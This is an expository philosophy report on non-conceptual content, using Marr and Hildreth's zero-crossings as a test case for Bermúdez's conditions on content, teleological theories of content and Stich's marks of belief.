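# Non-conceptual content and the accessibility requirement

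## What are non-conceptual content and subpersonal states?

Non-conceptual content is content that a state can have even if its bearer lacks the concepts needed to specify that content. A standard example comes from research on infants. In 1987, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon let babies watch a screen swing through a half circle until they lost interest. She then placed an object behind the screen, and when the screen seemed to swing through the object, the babies became interested again. They apparently expected the object to still be there and to block the screen, but it is much less clear that they had the concept of an object or of blocking.

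The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has done much to develop the idea of non-conceptual content. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), he and Cahen trace its explicit introduction to Gareth Evans, who used it in 1982 to describe the information that perception supplies to thought. Others have since applied it to animals and to the many stages of processing inside the visual system. These visual stages are the hard case because a person cannot notice them, describe them or reason with them, yet vision scientists routinely speak of them as representing edges and depths. Bermúdez thinks such talk can be literally true. His opponents impose an accessibility requirement, under which a state has content only if the subject can access it in some specified way. The dispute developed around human vision, but it now also bears on AI models, because researchers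 attribute content to components that training produces in them.

### Content and correctness

A state has content if it represents the world as being a certain way. It then has a correctness condition, which is the condition under which it represents the world correctly. The belief that the car is in the driveway is correct if the car is in the driveway, and incorrect otherwise. Tim Crane, in *The nonconceptual content of experience*, applies this minimal notion to perceptual experiences, the states of the visual system, and the rings of a tree. A tree with 70 rings is 70 years old, so its rings carry the information that it is 70 years old. Some philosophers deny that this kind of information is content, but Crane uses the tree only as an example and does not rely on their being wrong.

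Perception is a clearer example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer. Someone who has measured the lines believes that they are equal but still sees one as longer. She is therefore in two states with different correctness conditions, since her belief is correct while her experience is not. Crane concludes that perceptions are not beliefs, because an inclination to believe something should disappear in the face of conclusive evidence, and the illusion does not. The case also shows that a state inside a person can have a content that she rejects, which matters for the rest of the subject.

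Content differs from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries it. A sentence in ink and a pattern of firing in someone's cortex could both carry the content that the kettle is hot. Vehicle and content are easier to confuse in vision science than in the case of a written sentence, because a single technical term is often used for the vehicle, for what it represents and for a step in the mathematics.

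### What it takes to have a concept

A tree ring has a correctness condition, at least in the minimal sense, but no one thinks the tree has the concept of a year. A person presumably does need that concept to believe that she is 70 years old. What does the believer have that the tree lacks?

Crane explains concepts by their role in inference. Someone who believes that the kettle is hot and that the stove is hot, and who does not take the kettle for the stove, will tend to conclude that there are at least two hot things. If beliefs had no parts and were only true or false as wholes, nothing in them would explain why this inference is valid. The explanation requires an element, *hot*, that occurs in both beliefs with the same meaning. On Crane's account, concepts are the parts of beliefs that explain such inferences, and to possess a concept is to be in a network of states whose inferential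 relations depend in the right way on their contents. So nobody can have only one belief about cheese. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible and, arguably, that it is made of milk.

The best-known condition on conceptual thought is Evans's Generality Constraint. He held that to think that *x* is F is "the exercise of two separable capacities". One is the capacity to think of *x*, which the thinker could also use to think that *x* is G or H. The other is a conception of what it is to be F, which she could apply to other individuals. Someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the road is wet can therefore think that the road is hot and that the kettle is wet. Philosophers disagree about how far this freedom must extend. *The generality of particular thought* criticizes two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and offers a new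 argument for a weaker one.

How we define concepts affects how much content counts as non-conceptual. On a minimal definition, possessing the concept of an F requires only the ability to tell Fs from other things and act on them suitably. Bermúdez and Cahen concede in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that any evidence that infants represent the world would then be hard to distinguish from evidence that they represent it conceptually. Most of what is called non-conceptual content would then count as conceptual. At the other extreme, John McDowell ties concepts to the ability to justify one's judgements, which he takes to involve language, so on his view infants have no concepts. This report uses a definition between these two, on which a concept is a constituent of thought that its possessor can recombine with others in reasoning.

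### The conceptual constraint

The vocabulary of particle physics would be a bad way to describe someone's belief that her car is in the driveway. Even if the description picked out exactly the state of affairs that makes her belief true, she does not think of the car in that way. Bermúdez and Cahen generalise this point into what they call the conceptual constraint, on which what a person believes or says must be specified using only concepts that the person possesses.

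They find two thoughts behind it. The first is that a specification of content should be as faithful as possible to how the subject apprehends the world. The second is that how she apprehends it depends on the concepts she has. You can give up either thought without the other, and the results differ greatly depending on which one you give up.

Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Few believers understand the theory of possible worlds, so on this approach all content is non-conceptual, including the content of beliefs. The approach therefore abandons the demand for faithfulness. Its drawback is that content becomes coarse-grained. The belief that bachelors are unmarried men has the same content as the belief that unmarried men are unmarried men, because both are true in the same worlds. The approach also leaves no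 contrast between conceptual and non-conceptual content.

Most defenders of non-conceptual content keep the demand for faithfulness but deny that concepts exhaust how a subject apprehends the world. Evans asked, rhetorically, whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can discriminate. A shopper comparing two colour chips of very similar red can see that they differ, even if the only colour concept she has for either is "red". McDowell replied that she can think of each chip as having *that shade*, and that this counts as a concept. His critics answer that to have a concept of a shade, she should be able to recognise it again once the chip has gone, and people's memory for shades is coarser than their ability to tell them apart. Even if McDowell is right that the shopper has these concepts, a conceptualist must also show that she could not have had the experience without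 them.

Lifting the constraint lets a theorist describe a subject's states in words the subject would not understand. But the constraint also limited the contents anyone could ascribe to a believer to those her concepts allowed, so something else must now limit them. For conscious experience, the obvious candidate is how things look to the perceiver. Early visual processing has no such candidate, since things do not look any way to anybody at that stage. Bermúdez and Cahen list such stages among the cases where one can give up the link with concepts and still require a specification of content to be faithful, but it is hard to see what it would be faithful to. The limits must come from the state's role in the system, and Bermúdez has proposed conditions for this purpose.

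### Two readings of "non-conceptual"

Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that Evans's idea is ambiguous. On the state view, a state is non-conceptual if a subject can be in it without possessing the concepts that specify its content. Belief is a conceptual state because nobody can believe that a red triangle is present without possessing the concepts *red* and *triangle*. Conceptual and non-conceptual states could still have the same type of content on this view. The content view is the stronger claim that the contents themselves differ in kind. Perhaps beliefs have contents built out of concepts, while the content of an experience is something like a set of ways in which surfaces could fill the space around the perceiver, roughly as Christopher Peacocke specifies it.

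Crane's definition belongs with the state view. It says that a state S has non-conceptual content P if and only if a subject's being in S does not entail that she possesses the concepts that canonically characterise P. "Canonically" rules out descriptions that miss how the state presents the world. Thinking about Vienna may be identical with some brain state, and a thinker need not have the concept of that brain state, but a neural description does not specify what she is thinking. Because the definition concerns what being in S entails, a subject can possess all the relevant concepts and still be in a state with non-conceptual content, as long as she did not need them to be in it.

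Crane rejects a simpler definition of non-conceptual content as content without parts, because theories of vision assign plenty of structure to states that nobody regards as conceptual. The blog post *Concept Possession Isn’t Good Enough* raises a different objection, which concerns the appeal to concept possession. Opening a German bank account requires an address, but this requirement reveals nothing about the nature of the account or what is in it. Possessing a concept could likewise be a mere background condition for being in a state. The post proposes asking instead whether the subject must *exercise* the concept in being in the state.

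Philosophers disagree about whether the state view is really distinct from the content view. Bermúdez argued in 2007 that if belief and perception have the same type of content, the state view does not explain why only belief requires concepts. The natural explanation is that their contents differ, which is the content view. A defender of the state view can reply that belief and perception have different functional roles, and that only belief's role depends on conceptual capacities, but Bermúdez thinks this restates the difference without explaining it. Josefa Toribio also argues against the state view. She says that if a specification of content must be faithful to how a creature apprehends the world, a creature without concepts cannot have conceptual contents. The state view does, however, fit the everyday idea that a person can believe the very thing she sees, which is awkward if seeing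 and believing have different kinds of content.

The state view is enough for discussing the inner stages of vision. Although it is the weaker claim, it already raises the question of whether a state can have a correctness condition when its bearer lacks the concepts that specify that condition. The dispute over conscious experience does not settle this question. *The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* defends the thesis that conscious visual experiences are conceptual states, but is explicitly neutral about the unconscious states involved in visual processing. A philosopher could agree with McDowell about the experience of colour chips and with Bermúdez about the unconscious processing that precedes it.

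### Persons and their parts

Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels of explanation in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Explanations at the personal level ascribe states and capacities to the whole person, as when we say that someone recognises a painting, prefers Mexican food or judges a competition. Explanations at the subpersonal level ascribe them to parts of a person, as when cognitive scientists write that a region of the brain called the fusiform gyrus recognises faces, or that the early visual system judges depth from the differences between the two retinal images.

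The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch gave a typical subpersonal explanation in 1974 of working memory, which a person uses to do a sum in her head, for example. They divided it into a component that stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles visual and spatial information, and an executive that coordinates the two. These components have jobs that sound mental, but none of the jobs belongs directly to the person. Some philosophers think that describing parts of a person in mental terms is a mistake, or at best a useful fiction. Dennett, whom the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes, defends the practice on the grounds that parts of the brain do things so much like guessing and deciding that it is reasonable to stretch the ordinary words to cover them.

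Writers use the distinction in two ways, sometimes for two levels of explanation and sometimes for two sorts of thing to be explained. In what follows a subpersonal state is simply a state that one ascribes to a part or subsystem of a person. (Stephen Stich's "subdoxastic" states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs, overlap heavily with these.)

A state can belong to a person who is unaware of it, so consciousness is a poor criterion for separating personal from subpersonal states. Most people believe that oranges are not green without ever having considered the matter, and the belief is theirs. English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house" without knowing that they are ordering adjectives, yet it seems natural to credit them with the ability. A criterion of awareness would also make subpersonal states inaccessible by definition,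 when the dispute is over whether inaccessibility has any bearing on content. An alternative criterion is integration, on which a capacity belongs to the person when it plays a suitable part in her behaviour as a whole.

### A zero-crossing

Philosophers' favourite example of a subpersonal state comes from *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth 1980), which tries to explain how a visual system could derive a description of edges from only the light intensity at each point of an image. The paper starts from the premise that edges usually produce abrupt changes in intensity. Where intensity changes fastest, its rate of change (the first derivative) reaches a peak, and the rate of change of that rate (the second derivative) passes through zero. *Vision* (Marr 1982) defines a zero-crossing as a place where a function's value passes from positive to negative.

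A row of eight pixels is enough to see how it works. Let the intensities be 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50: a dark region on the left, a bright one on the right, and a short ramp between them. The steps from each pixel to the next are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0. The second difference at a pixel is the step out of it minus the step into it, or

$$d_i = I_{i+1} - 2I_i + I_{i-1}.$$

This gives 40 − 40 + 10 = 10 at the fourth pixel and 50 − 80 + 20 = −10 at the fifth. The two end pixels each lack a neighbour, which leaves six values.

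| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | – | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | – |

The sign changes between the fourth and fifth pixels, where intensity jumps from 20 to 40, the largest step in the row. A process that detects only sign changes will therefore find the steepest part of the ramp.

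Real images contain small fluctuations that also produce sign changes. In the row 10, 10, 11, 10, 10, where one point differs by a single unit, the second differences are 1, −2, 1, so the sign changes twice. Marr and Hildreth therefore blur the image first, by averaging each point with its neighbours according to a bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which removes detail much finer than the width of the curve. In two dimensions they combine the blurring and the differentiation in a single filter, $\nabla^2 G$, where $G$ is the Gaussian and $\nabla^2$, the Laplacian, is a second derivative that favours no orientation. They apply the filter at several widths because a soft shadow and a scratch are changes at different scales. Marr connected these filters with psychophysical evidence for four channels at each point of the human visual field, whose central regions measure about 3.1, 6.2, 11.7 and 21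 minutes of arc at the middle of the gaze.

A zero-crossing in one channel marks a change of intensity in the image at one scale, which is not yet an edge. The University of Edinburgh's *Zero Crossing Detector*, a guide to the technique, warns that such crossings also occur in places that are hard to associate with edges. Marr and Hildreth rely on what they call the spatial coincidence assumption to infer physical causes from the image. If crossings with the same position and orientation appear in channels over a continuous range of sizes, the system may take them to indicate one physical cause, such as a shadow, a change of surface colouring or a change in depth.

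The word "zero-crossing" could refer to three things. The first is the change of sign in the filtered values, which is mathematical. The second is the state of the visual system that registers this change; Marr and Hildreth suggested that some cells in the visual cortex do this. The third is what that state represents, if it represents anything. A reasonable candidate is that light intensity changes most steeply *here*, along this orientation, at this scale. If the light on all eight pixels had been uniform and a fault in the receptors had produced the ramp, the computation would have been exactly the same, but it would be natural to call the resulting state incorrect. Whether we are entitled to call it that is a large part of the dispute.

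Marr's theory has had mixed success. In his 2009 foreword to Marr's book, Shimon Ullman says that the work on edge detection has had a lasting influence on computer vision, but that a full understanding of the early visual cortex is almost as elusive as it was thirty years before. Neurophysiologists still often treat the first area of this cortex as a bank of filters, and signals from higher areas seem to affect it more than Marr supposed. The philosophical question arises despite these doubts, as long as vision has some early stages of roughly this kind.

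### Lacking the concept and lacking the report

An ordinary perceiver does not have the concept of a zero-crossing. To have it she would need some idea of a second derivative, and people saw edges before anyone invented calculus. Even if a simpler specification, such as "the brightness changes here", used only concepts that every adult has, the state would still be non-conceptual by Crane's definition, because she does not need those concepts to be in it.

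The visual system's own descriptions have parts that recombine as concepts do, even if the perceiver has no matching concepts. For example, one edge description produced by Marr and Hildreth's program records a position of (104, 23), an orientation of 120, a contrast of −25, a length of 25 and a width of 4. An edge at that position could have had any other orientation. But these elements do not combine with anything else the person thinks. She cannot use the element for position (104, 23) to think that her kettle is there, or to make an inference about kettles. This is why the Generality Constraint has to concern the thinker's reasoning at large, and why recombination within one narrow domain does not satisfy it.

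The perceiver also cannot report a zero-crossing, though she can report edges. In *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes*, observers traced the edges they saw in photographs, and the places they all traced often contained large, abrupt changes in luminance. But a traced edge belongs to the scene as she sees it, after the visual system has combined its channels and done much further processing. Looking at a door frame, she cannot tell that the narrowest channel has a crossing at a certain point, or that the crossing in the widest channel lies slightly to one side.

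These two inabilities go together in most people, but they are independent. Ellen Hildreth has the concept of a zero-crossing if anyone does. If her theory is right, her visual system is full of states that register zero-crossings, yet she is no better able to report them than someone who has never heard of a derivative. She could look at the door frame and say that there must be a zero-crossing near the edge, but she would be inferring this from the theory and the edge she sees. She could make the same inference about the visual system of anyone standing beside her. A course in mathematics can teach someone the missing concept without making the state any more accessible to them.

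The shopper with her colour chips is arguably in the reverse position. She has no standing concept for the precise shade in front of her, but she can attend to it, match it against other samples and tell someone that it is slightly darker than its neighbour. Unconscious beliefs separate concepts from awareness in another way. A person who believes that the earth goes round the sun needs the relevant concepts to hold that belief, even though she seldom has it in mind.

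An argument about one of these facts therefore can't be used as an argument about the other. The shades of red may persuade someone that a perceiver can represent what she has no concepts for, but the shopper is conscious of the shades, so they provide no evidence about states of which nobody is conscious. Someone who accepts that perceivers can represent what they have no concepts for may still doubt that the zero-crossing has content, on the ground that it represents nothing *to her*. That objection concerns access. The perceiver relies on such states whenever she finds her way through a door, but she will never be able to say what they represent, and the question is whether this counts against their having content.

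## What does Bermúdez require before a state counts as having content?

Bermúdez sets four conditions for a state to represent, and none of them requires the subject to have access to the state. The state must help to explain behaviour that no simple law connects with the stimulus. It must also be able to interact with the creature's other states, have elements that can occur in other representations, and be capable of being wrong. A zero-crossing clearly meets some of these conditions, but meets others only if they are interpreted loosely.

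Bermúdez (1995), in *Non-Conceptual Content*, opposed the view that only the personal-level states of everyday psychology, such as beliefs and desires, have content. His argument has three steps:

1. A general account of behaviour driven by representations yields certain basic conditions, and a state that meets them has content.
2. The conditions are neutral on whether the creature possesses concepts.
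3. Some states in perceptual experience meet them, and so do some states in subpersonal information-processing systems.

It follows that some subpersonal states have content, and that the perceiver need not have the concepts that specify it. In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), Bermúdez explains why an account of behaviour should tell us which states have content, and sets out the conditions a state must meet to have it.

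### Why a correctness condition is not enough

Christopher Peacocke had proposed in 1992 that a state has content if and only if it has a correctness condition. Bermúdez thinks this tells us what a state's content is once we know that it has one, but gives us no way of finding out which states have content. We could easily write a correctness condition for the rings of a tree: they are correct if and only if their number equals the tree's age in years. But on the strict definition of information that he takes from Fred Dretske, the rings carry information about the tree's age because a law connects the two, and as long as the law holds, the rings can never be wrong. (Real trees do sometimes skip a ring in a bad year. By the strict definition their rings then carry no information about exact age, which is still different from carrying misinformation.)

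Bermúdez holds that representations differ from tree rings because some explanations of behaviour need them. A mechanistic explanation connects a stimulus to a bodily movement through a law or mechanism. An intentional explanation appeals to what the creature wants and how it takes its surroundings to be. His principle of parsimony is that we should appeal to representations only where no simpler mechanistic explanation will do. Whether a creature's states have content therefore depends on what is needed to explain its behaviour.

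### The four conditions

The condition on behaviour excludes reflexes. If a creature always moves away from a certain stimulus, the stimulus and the creature's wiring completely explain the movement, and a representation between stimulus and movement would add nothing to the explanation.

The condition also excludes some learned behaviour that looks more intelligent. Rats that repeatedly hear a tone before food arrives in a magazine learn to approach the magazine when the tone sounds. In 1979, Holland tested whether they represent the approach as a way of getting food. He used an omission schedule, in which a rat gets no food if it approaches during the tone. A rat that approached in order to get food should have learned to stop, but the rats kept approaching. Bermúdez takes this as strong evidence that they do not represent the connection between approaching and getting food. However, the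 experiment does not exclude the possibility that they represent that food is coming and then approach automatically, so he has to rely on parsimony to reject it.

Bermúdez's second requirement is that a state "admit of cognitive integration", meaning that it can interact with other representations and with the creature's motivations. For example, a representation of a predator can affect behaviour when no predator is there, as when an animal leaves its shelter because it detects nothing that resembles one. Such integration requires pathways between states and some ability to register how the present surroundings resemble earlier ones. The requirement excludes states that only connect one stimulus with one response.

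Bermúdez requires structure because integration depends on it. An animal might see food in an exposed place with a predator nearby. To do more than react to the food by eating or to the predator by fleeing, it must work out whether it could reach the food unnoticed and whether the food is worth the risk. This requires separating the food from the predator in its representation and combining each with elements of other representations. A smoke alarm's tone lacks this structure because no part of it stands for the smoke or for the kitchen.

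This is a weaker demand than Evans's Generality Constraint, because the elements of non-conceptual states recombine only in limited ways that depend on the creature's behaviour and environment. Bermúdez requires the vehicle to have structure too, because otherwise the elements of the content could have no effects, but it need not resemble a sentence. He mentions Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, in which a neural network multiplies a pattern for an item by a pattern for its role.

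The requirement that misrepresentation be possible excludes the tree rings. Bermúdez connects it with the condition on behaviour. If a response invariably follows a stimulus, we can explain it by how things are. We need to mention how the creature *takes* things to be only when it can respond in the absence of the stimulus, or register the stimulus and fail to respond. He borrows an explanation of how this can happen from Jerry Fodor. A dedicated transducer, which is a device sensitive to one specific property, can produce an invariant response. A creature can detect other properties only by inferring them from what its transducers pick up, and such inferences can be mistaken.

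But a correlation can break down without any error. A doorbell with damp wiring sometimes rings when nobody has pressed it, and we call this a false alarm only because we installed the bell to announce visitors. A damp twig that snaps unpredictably underfoot is just as unreliable, but it misrepresents nothing. A state can therefore be in error only if something sets a standard that it fails to meet, and the four conditions do not specify what sets that standard.

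Bermúdez treats the four conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Beliefs and other propositional attitudes satisfy all four, so he concludes that anything else that satisfies them has content because of features it shares with beliefs. A critic could reply that beliefs get their content from some further feature, perhaps that their subjects can usually report them and reason with them. Bermúdez's best reply is that explaining behaviour requires no fifth condition. This will not persuade someone who thinks that content has a purpose besides explaining behaviour, such as capturing how the world is for a subject.

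### How a zero-crossing fares

Bermúdez's discussion of Marr in the book is mainly about a later stage of vision. In Marr's theory, the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of objects before it classifies them, and Bermúdez compares this with the effects of certain brain injuries. People with associative agnosia can copy a drawing fairly well even when they cannot recognise the object by sight, though they may recognise it by touch. They seem to divide the scene into bodies without knowing what the bodies are. A state that represents such bodies may well meet the four conditions, because it has obvious parts and can affect a wide range of behaviour. A zero-crossing is a harder test because it occurs long before the visual system has found any bodies.

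It is doubtful that zero-crossings play the role in behaviour that content requires. Where a perceiver walks depends on what she wants and believes, so no simple law connects the light reaching her eyes with her movements. Zero-crossings help to explain how she gets through a door, but so does the lens of her eye, which represents nothing. Contributing to flexible behaviour therefore can't be enough for a state to have content.

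The causes of a zero-crossing do not help show that it has content, because the filters derive it from light intensities in a fixed way, much as a dedicated transducer would. Its effects are more promising because they depend on other states. By the spatial coincidence assumption, a crossing indicates a physical cause only if other channels agree. But the whole stage still assigns one description to each image, and applying Bermúdez's principle of parsimony strictly might lead us to explain it without representations. His account was designed to establish when *creatures* represent their surroundings, and it is unclear what the "behaviour" of a visual stage would be.

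Zero-crossings are integrated within vision, since crossings in different channels combine and later stages use the result. But they do not combine directly with desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the states that register them as operating independently of the person's beliefs and other attitudes. Whether these states meet Bermúdez's integration requirement depends on whether he means that the state itself must interact with beliefs and desires, or whether an indirect route to action through the rest of vision is enough. This isolation from beliefs and desires, called encapsulation, also causes trouble for his account in cases other than zero-crossings. Marr and Hildreth's theory also shows no sign of comparison over time, since it derives edges from a single image.

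The structure condition seems the easiest to meet. A zero-crossing's position, orientation and scale can each recur in other zero-crossings. Marr and Hildreth's edge descriptions also record position and orientation separately, so both the content and its vehicle have structure.

The brain may work differently. One cell might fire for a vertical crossing at the centre of gaze, and another for one slightly to the left. We describe both states as having the element *vertical*, but the two cells need not share any part. Whether the vehicle has the required structure depends on how later stages use the cells. If a later process responds to vertical crossings in the same way wherever they occur, orientation has an effect of its own, and a grid with one cell for each pair of position and orientation even has the form of a simple tensor product. If every cell has its own unrelated effects, the structure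 exists only in our description.

### A change of light or an edge?

Whether a zero-crossing can misrepresent depends on what it represents. There are at least three candidates. The crossing might represent only that the light on the retina changes steeply at a certain point. It might represent that something in the scene causes a change there, which could be a shadow, a change in surface colouring or the boundary of an object. Or it might represent that an object's surface ends there, which is what "edge" ordinarily means. Four situations could produce the same crossing:

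| What produces the crossing | "The light changes here" | "Something in the scene causes a change here" | "A surface ends here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge of a table | correct | correct | correct |
| A shadow on a flat wall | correct | correct | incorrect |
| A floater, a speck inside the eye that casts a shadow on the retina | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| A fault in the receptors under uniform light | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

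The computation is the same in every row, so studying it more closely would not tell us which column is right. The perceiver's judgement does not settle this either. She may see that the dark patch on the wall is a shadow, but later stages of vision could have derived this from a crossing that represented only a change of light.

A teleological theory of content, developed largely from Ruth Millikan's work, explains a state's content by the state's history. A mechanism's proper function is what it should do, usually because evolution selected it for doing that. The heart's proper function is to pump blood, and a heart that has stopped pumping still has that function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory might specify the content of an early visual state by the edges that that stage of visual processing evolved to identify. The stage then works incorrectly if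 it responds to a sudden contrast in light that no edge has produced. If "edge" means the boundary of a surface, responding to a shadow is an error.

The appeal to function provides the standard that the four conditions lacked. Early vision has a function it can fail to perform, whereas a damp twig has no function of snapping for anyone and tree rings do not exist in order to indicate age. Bermúdez's other conditions are still needed, however, because something can have a proper function without meeting them. The blink reflex presumably evolved to protect the eye and can misfire, yet he would not count it as driven by a representation.

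It is less clear that early vision has the function of finding edges. Selection acted on whole animals, which benefited from seeing objects. One filter channel may have contributed to this only by marking changes of light, leaving later stages to distinguish shadows from boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy elsewhere describes the relevant states as having the function of registering zero-crossings for subsequent analysis. On that description, the shadow does not produce an error, because the channel has performed its function. Shadows also give an animal information about shape and about where the light comes from, so a stage that ignored them would have served it badly.

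The modest content seems best supported for a crossing in a single channel, while content about the scene better fits the description that combines the channels. But the modest content also makes the crossing more like the tree rings, because the crossing and the change of light almost always occur together when the receptors and filters work normally. Error is possible only when something malfunctions. Defenders of proper function can accept this, since the function sets a standard that a malfunction fails to meet. This is harder for someone who relies on Fodor's explanation of error, because the channel involves no inference from the change of light to anything further.

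A theory that relies on history also faces a familiar objection. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man, created by chance in a lightning strike. Swampman's visual system has no evolutionary history, so on the teleological theory it has no proper functions and its states represent nothing, even though he would find his way through a door as well as anyone. Some teleological theorists accept this result. Bermúdez would find it harder to accept, because he began from the explanation of behaviour, and Swampman's behaviour seems to need the same explanation as the man's.

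### Can a creature have content without any concepts?

If the conditions for content do not mention concepts, a creature with no concepts should be able to satisfy them. Peacocke called this claim the Autonomy Thesis and argued against it in 1992. The definition of non-conceptual content does not settle whether it is true, since a subject who does not need the concepts that specify a state's content might still need others.

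Peacocke's argument concerns content about places in an objective world. Suppose a fox sees a stream ahead. For its state to represent a place, the fox must be able to identify the same stream later when it arrives from the other side. To do this, it needs an integrated representation of its surroundings that it updates as it moves, which it can do correctly only if it also tracks its own position. Peacocke held that a creature could not represent its own changing position without at least a rudimentary concept of the first person. So a creature with no concepts could have no genuine spatial content.

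Bermúdez replied in 1994 that the last step does not follow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed that representing the layout of the environment and representing one's own place in it go together, but argued that both could be non-conceptual. Perception already contains information about the perceiver. *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* (Bermúdez and Macpherson, 1998) cites experiments in which the walls of a room moved while the floor stayed still. The subjects felt as if they were moving and compensated for it. The pattern of visual motion thus specifies the perceiver's own movement, and it is hard to see why using this information should require a concept of oneself. The paper also rejects Evans's restriction of experience to creatures that think with concepts.

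Peacocke was not persuaded of the Autonomy Thesis at first, but he accepted it in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to agree that a creature could have the relevant spatial capacities without concepts or even any notion of the first person. That goes further than Bermúdez, who had replaced the first-person concept with non-conceptual first-person contents.

Peacocke's change of mind removes an objection to autonomy, but the positive case depends on examples such as Baillargeon's infants. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks such infants already have an initial concept of an object. Bermúdez disagrees, because he thinks applying a concept is something one does for reasons. If an infant is surprised when something passes through a shadow, it would be odd to accuse her of an unjustified judgement, when her visual processing has simply failed to distinguish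 shadows from objects. He contrasts her with four-year-olds in a study by Susan Carey. Carey told the children that people have a green organ inside them called a spleen, then asked whether a toy monkey or a live worm was more likely to have one. They chose the worm, although the monkey looks much more like a person. We can explain their choice only by supposing that they reasoned about living things and their insides.

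If the infants lack the concept of an object but see a world of bounded things, they have content without the matching concept. Bermúdez goes further and denies that they have any concepts, because he thinks having concepts requires being able to justify at least some of one's inferences, which only language makes possible. This is the weakest part of the case. A critic can reply that a creature with concepts needs only to make justified judgements, not to be able to justify them. On that view, the infants could have a few simple concepts, in which case they would not be an example of content without any concepts.

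An adult human has concepts, so the zero-crossings in her visual system could have content even if the Autonomy Thesis were false. The thesis matters for animals that have similar early vision but no concepts, since it would be strange if the same computation had content in one species and none in another. Peacocke's original argument would not have applied to the modest content of zero-crossings anyway, because a point on the retina is not a place in an objective world, and marking a change of light there does not require an animal to know its own location.

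### Does non-conceptual content have to be a different kind of content?

Bermúdez's conditions apply to states, but in 2007 he objected that the state view does not explain why only beliefs require concepts. An argument about belief in his 1998 book helps to show why he thinks the explanation must lie in the content. He argues that a belief's content depends partly on the inferences the belief makes rational. The content also depends on its constituents, so the constituents must themselves have a role in giving reasons, and they must have it essentially. He calls constituents that we identify by such a role "concepts". An experience can also give someone a reason to believe something, but he denies that this identifies the experience's constituents.

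A defender of the state view could try to explain the difference by how the states feel, since experiences have a phenomenal character and beliefs arguably do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bermúdez answers that it is unclear why lacking phenomenal character should make a state depend on concepts. Zero-crossings support his answer, since they also lack phenomenal character but do not require concepts.

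The better reply appeals to functional roles. Bermúdez regards it as a restatement of the difference, but it can explain more than he allows. One role of a belief is to serve as a premise in reasoning about any subject. If concepts are constituents that a thinker can recombine in reasoning, a creature without concepts could not have a state with that role, whatever kind of content the state had. A zero-crossing's role is to provide input to the next stage of vision, which requires no such ability. Ellen Hildreth might believe that the light changes steeply at a certain point on her retina while her visual system is in a state with the same correctness condition. She would need concepts for the belief and not for the visual state, but nothing so far requires the two to differ in content. Bermúdez could insist that the belief's role in reasoning requires a content with freely recombinable parts.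 A defender of the state view can answer that the parts belong to the vehicle of the belief.

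## What kinds of access have philosophers required, and of which states?

Some philosophers require access for a state to be a belief, others for it to be a conscious experience, and a few for it to have any content at all. By access, they may mean that the subject can report what the state represents, reason with it, or be conscious of it. A perceiver has none of these kinds of access to her zero-crossings, so depending on the requirement, zero-crossings don't count as beliefs, as conscious experiences, or as states with content.

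Bermúdez claims that zero-crossings have content, but he never claimed that they are beliefs or experiences. He can therefore accept that belief and experience require access, and that zero-crossings are neither. Only an access requirement on content contradicts him. An opponent who starts from a requirement on belief or experience needs a further premise to reach content, for example that no other states have content, and Bermúdez has argued against that premise.

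### Stich's two marks of belief

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asked why we call some states beliefs but not others that help to produce beliefs. He called these other states subdoxastic. In one of his examples, a speaker who hears a new sentence can usually tell whether it is grammatical, but cannot say how he knows. Presumably his mind stores information about the grammar of his language, and the states that store it led to his belief about the sentence.

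In another example, Bela Julesz showed people two 100-by-100 grids of random black and white dots, one to each eye. They saw no depth when the grids were identical. When Julesz shifted a section of one grid sideways, they saw that section in front of the rest or behind it. Some state in them must have registered the mismatch between the two retinal images, but all they could say was that some dots looked nearer. In a third case, E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched one and generally could not identify any difference between the two.

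Stich's first mark of belief is access to consciousness, which for him covers several abilities. A cooperative adult who believes that *p* will generally say so if someone asks whether *p*. She can also say whether she *believes* that *p*, a separate ability that toddlers often lack even when they have the first. And when she attends to the matter, she has a characteristic conscious experience, even if paralysis or a wish to deceive keeps her from saying so. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by requiring only that the subject would have access if no mechanism were blocking it. He is much more reluctant to recognise beliefs that are inaccessible to consciousness by their nature, as the stored rules of grammar and the states that register retinal mismatch seem to be.

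The photographs are harder to classify. Some of Hess's subjects might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, much as a woman thinking of something else can give her mother's maiden name when asked. But Stich thinks the woman believed all along that this was her mother's name, whereas a question about the pupils would have led the subjects to start forming a new belief. He explains the difference by his second mark, inferential integration: almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Someone who believes that the pupils and earlobes are both larger in one photograph may infer that several features are larger, but is unlikely to do so if their state about the pupils is only subdoxastic.

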